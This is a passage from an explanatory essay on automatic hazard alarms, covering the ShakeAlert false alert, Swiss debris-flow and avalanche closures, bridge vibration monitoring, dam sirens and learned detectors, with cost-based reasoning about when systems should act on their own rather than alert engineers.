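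USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth was broken, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. Because the five false readings came from only three separate errors, their agreement was weaker evidence of an earthquake than five independent readings would have been. A program that counted stations on the same communications link as a single vote would have counted three votes instead of five. Three might still have been enough for an alert, depending on the system's rules, and a stricter rule would also delay real alerts in areas with few stations.

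USGS lists the phone services that delivered the alert but does not mention any train, lift or valve that responded to it. The Japanese case is therefore the better documented example of a false warning that led to automatic action.

### Closing roads and railways in the Alps

A debris flow is a fast surge of water, mud and rock down a mountain channel. Like an earthquake, it leaves no time for a meeting. A large rockslide, by contrast, may creep for weeks before it falls. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2016), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, build a classification on this difference:

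| Class | What it detects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | An event already under way, such as a debris flow | The system, using fixed thresholds |
| Warning system | Early signs of an event, such as a slope speeding up | Experts, after the system alerts them |
| Forecasting system | Conditions that make events likely, such as unstable snow | Experts, who review the data regularly |

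The classes also differ in how well people tolerate false alarms. Hikers stopped at a red light are less tolerant than the operators who receive messages from the rockslide warning system at Preonzo. In a study of that system, Sättele (2015), *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*, ignores the effect of false alarms on compliance because the operators like to receive messages regularly.

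The thesis measures this for the Illgraben, a Swiss torrent with unusually many debris flows. Ground-vibration sensors (geophones) and radars high in the catchment trigger sirens and red lights at three crossings, 5 to 15 minutes before the flow arrives. Sättele used 883 days of recordings that included 44 debris flows. The best geophone had a detection probability of 99.2 per cent and a false-alarm probability of 0.01 per cent a day.

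Those two figures are less certain than they look. They come from curves that Sättele fitted to the recordings, and even a system that detected all 44 events could have a true miss rate of 1 in 15. Still, 44 events is a lot for this field, because most slopes and nearly all bridges have none on record.

A second geophone, further down, did much worse. With a threshold of 50 impulses a second, it would detect 56 per cent of debris flows and give a false alarm on 2.2 per cent of ordinary days. Raising the threshold to 200 cuts false alarms to 0.15 per cent, but also cuts detections to 38 per cent. Sättele attributes the differences between sensors mainly to their location, so moving a sensor may help more than improving the software. The best rule for combining the sensors was to sound the alarm if the top geophone detected a flow, or if at least one geophone and one radar lower down agreed.

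Sättele then multiplies the detection probability by the share of people who obey. The thesis assumes that 95 per cent obey a light they trust and that fewer obey as false alarms become more common. With the best geophone's figures, the system removes about 94 per cent of the risk. If false alarms came on 1 per cent of ordinary days, or three or four times a year, the figure would fall to 81 per cent. But the estimates of obedience come from pedestrians and cyclists at traffic lights and from the laboratory experiment by Bliss and colleagues, so the size of the drop is a guess.

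A barrier makes it less important that people obey warnings. At Randa, also in Switzerland, small avalanches fall from a glacier several times a day, and a few each winter reach the railway and road in the valley. Geoprevent's *Avalanche detection with automatic closure and reopening of road and rail* (2019), the supplier's own account, describes a radar that controls the traffic lights for both. When an avalanche enters an upper zone, the radar closes the railway, with 60 seconds' warning. If the avalanche continues into a lower zone, the radar also closes the road, with 30 seconds' warning.

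In a test winter with more than 500 recorded events, no avalanche reached the route in 95 per cent of the cases that would have closed it. That would be a terrible rate of needless trips for the reactor, but it can be acceptable for a road. Suppose a closure costs $50 in waiting time, and an avalanche that reaches the road has a 1 in 50 chance of killing someone, at a loss of $5 million. Closing is then worthwhile when the chance of an avalanche reaching the road is above 0.05 per cent. The measured chance was 5 per cent, a hundred times higher.

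Frequent closures are bearable only because they are short. If the avalanche stops before reaching the route, the lights reopen it automatically. If the avalanche reaches the route, somebody has to inspect the track and road first, for instance by webcam. Automatic reopening is a good exception to the rule that only people restart operations, because the radar has measured that the hazard is over. On 5 February 2019, a few days after the company switched on automatic closure, a large avalanche reached the tracks 2 minutes and 17 seconds after the closure, while a train was waiting at the signal.

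The same approach works for other hazards. Geoprevent's *Reliable alerting* lists a rockfall radar that closes a road with traffic lights and a debris-flow alarm that turns signals red on the Rhaetian Railway, but gives no error rates for either.

### Inferring damage from vibration

A bridge failure is seldom as easy to detect as an avalanche. In structural health monitoring, engineers try to infer damage from small changes in vibration, strain (stretching relative to length) or tilt. A bridge vibrates most readily at its natural frequencies, each proportional to √(*k*/*m*), where *k* is stiffness and *m* is mass. A crack reduces stiffness, which lowers these frequencies. If the whole bridge loses 10 per cent of its stiffness, each frequency falls by about 5 per cent.

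Traffic that adds 10 per cent to a bridge's mass lowers its natural frequencies by about 5 per cent. Temperature changes them more. On the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which engineers monitored for most of a year before its demolition, the main frequencies varied by 14 to 18 per cent, largely because asphalt stiffens when it freezes. Temperature also affects strain gauge readings. Steel that warms by 20°C lengthens by about 240 parts in a million, often more than a heavy truck would stretch it.

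Serious local damage may barely change the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates. In 1993 researchers cut through a main girder of a condemned bridge on Interstate 40 in New Mexico in four stages. The lowest frequency was 2.48 hertz before they started, 2.52 after the second cut and 2.46 after the third. It fell clearly, to 2.30, only after the fourth cut had severed the bottom flange. A monitor that tracked only this frequency would have reported the damage very late.

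Engineers can train a model to predict the frequency from temperature and traffic, then look for damage in the difference between the measured and predicted values. This helps, but the model needs at least a full year of data, and a record cold spell can still look like damage.

Even a good correction leaves many false alarms. Suppose a monitor on a bridge tests one reading an hour and raises an alarm when it is at least three standard deviations below the expected value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the monitor will raise about 12 false alarms a year. Roughly one US bridge in 5,000 collapses each year, many of them because of floods or collisions. Even if the monitor detected every collapse in advance, only about one alarm in 60,000 would be real.

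### Deciding to close a bridge

In May 2021 inspectors found a fractured beam on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, Tennessee, and had the police close it at once. The bridge stayed shut for nearly three months, and the trucking industry put its own losses at $2.4 million a day, or $100,000 an hour. Assuming a collapse would cost $500 million, closing such a bridge for an hour's inspection is worthwhile when the chance of a collapse is above 1 in 5,000. The chance that an alarm signals a collapse, 1 in 60,000, is far below that, so the monitor should alert an engineer without stopping traffic.

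The right decision changes when something has just hit the bridge. Zonta, Glisic and Adriaenssens (2014) analysed an imagined truck collision with Streicker Bridge, a footbridge at Princeton University that carries strain sensors. In their example, the bridge manager initially puts the chance of severe damage at 30 per cent. A month's closure costs about $140,000 and a failure about $880,000, so the manager should close the bridge when the chance of severe damage is above 16 per cent. At 30 per cent, leaving it open would cost $264,000 on average, so the manager should close it even without a sensor reading.

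The sensors can then justify reopening. Lowering the probability of damage from 30 to 16 per cent takes a reading about 2.3 times as likely from a sound bridge as from a damaged one, which is weak evidence. But $880,000 is a low estimate of the loss from a failure. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. Adding one death to the loss lowers the threshold to about 1 per cent, and the reading would then have to be about 42 times as likely from a sound bridge. A manager who used the method without checking the loss estimate could reopen a bridge on far too little evidence.

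The collision raises the probability more than any sensor reading does. It would therefore make sense to give a monitor authority to close a bridge only during a limited period after an earthquake, flood or vehicle strike, much as California's utilities use faster relay settings when fire risk is high.

The signals should also stop vehicles before the bridge and let those already on it drive off. Queued vehicles stand closer together than moving ones, so a red light at the far end could put more weight on a damaged span than leaving the bridge open.

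### Dam sirens and false evacuations

Cheap automatic devices can guard against some dam hazards. At Taum Sauk in Missouri, pumps filled a reservoir on top of a hill. In December 2005 the reservoir overflowed because its water-level gauges had come loose and read too low, and the backup sensors that should have stopped the pumps were too high on the wall. The wall gave way, and the flood swept away a family of five, who all survived. As at Buncefield, a simple interlock is a suitable safeguard, provided that somebody checks it.

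Sounding a siren is different because people can get hurt while evacuating. In 2011 more than 50 patients died during or soon after the hurried evacuation of hospitals and care homes near the Fukushima nuclear plant. Suppose a dam failure would kill 200 people in a town of 10,000, and evacuating the town kills one person in 100,000. Counting only deaths, sounding the siren is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 0.05 per cent. If the town also has 100 frail care-home residents, each with a 1 in 50 chance of dying in the move, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. Moving those residents to an upper floor instead, if the water would not reach it, could lower the threshold.

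Two dams owned by the mining company Vale in Brazil show both kinds of error. On 25 January 2019 a dam of mining waste at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people, and the sirens did not sound. Two weeks later, sirens below another Vale dam, at Barão de Cocais, sent several hundred people from their homes at night. That dam held, but years later many of them still had not gone home. The evacuation may have been right on the evidence available, especially so soon after Brumadinho. But a threshold calculation should include the possibility that an evacuation displaces people for years rather than for one night.

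False evacuations also happen when people control the sirens. Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026) reports that officials in Washington State mistakenly sounded tsunami sirens along the coast after a distant earthquake in Alaska. Residents fled, and the emergency number received a surge of calls that could have delayed help for other people.

The Alpine distinction between alarms and warnings suggests a sensible design for dams. Slow changes, such as rising seepage or a moving wall, should go to an engineer, who has hours or days to investigate. A sudden rise in the river just below the dam may mean floodwater is already on its way. If two separate gauges measure the rise and no planned release explains it, the siren should sound automatically.

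### What learned detectors do now

Learned detectors have made the most visible progress where events are common. In 2021 Chmiel and colleagues trained a model on ground vibrations at the Illgraben. It detected all 13 confirmed debris flows in data from 2020, and it could add tens of minutes of warning because it did not need sensors in the channel. Detecting 13 out of 13 is still compatible with missing one flow in five. Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several learned models on vibrations from the same torrent. These models are used in research and do not control the lights at the crossings.

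Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which use the phones' motion sensors, have a much longer record. Allen and colleagues (2025) reported only three false alerts among nearly 1,300 events. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. As in Nevada, a shared cause had produced matching signals in separate sensors. The system alerts people but does not control trains or valves.

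As of late 2026, no learned detector appears to stop trains, close a public bridge or sound a dam siren on its own. The automatic systems at the Illgraben and on Japan's railways use thresholds and formulas that engineers wrote. A site like Randa would be a reasonable place to try a learned model that can act without a person, because a needless closure lasts only minutes and one winter provides hundreds of events to test the model on. A dam may not have a single such event in a century, so a learned model there should alert an engineer and have no connection to the siren.
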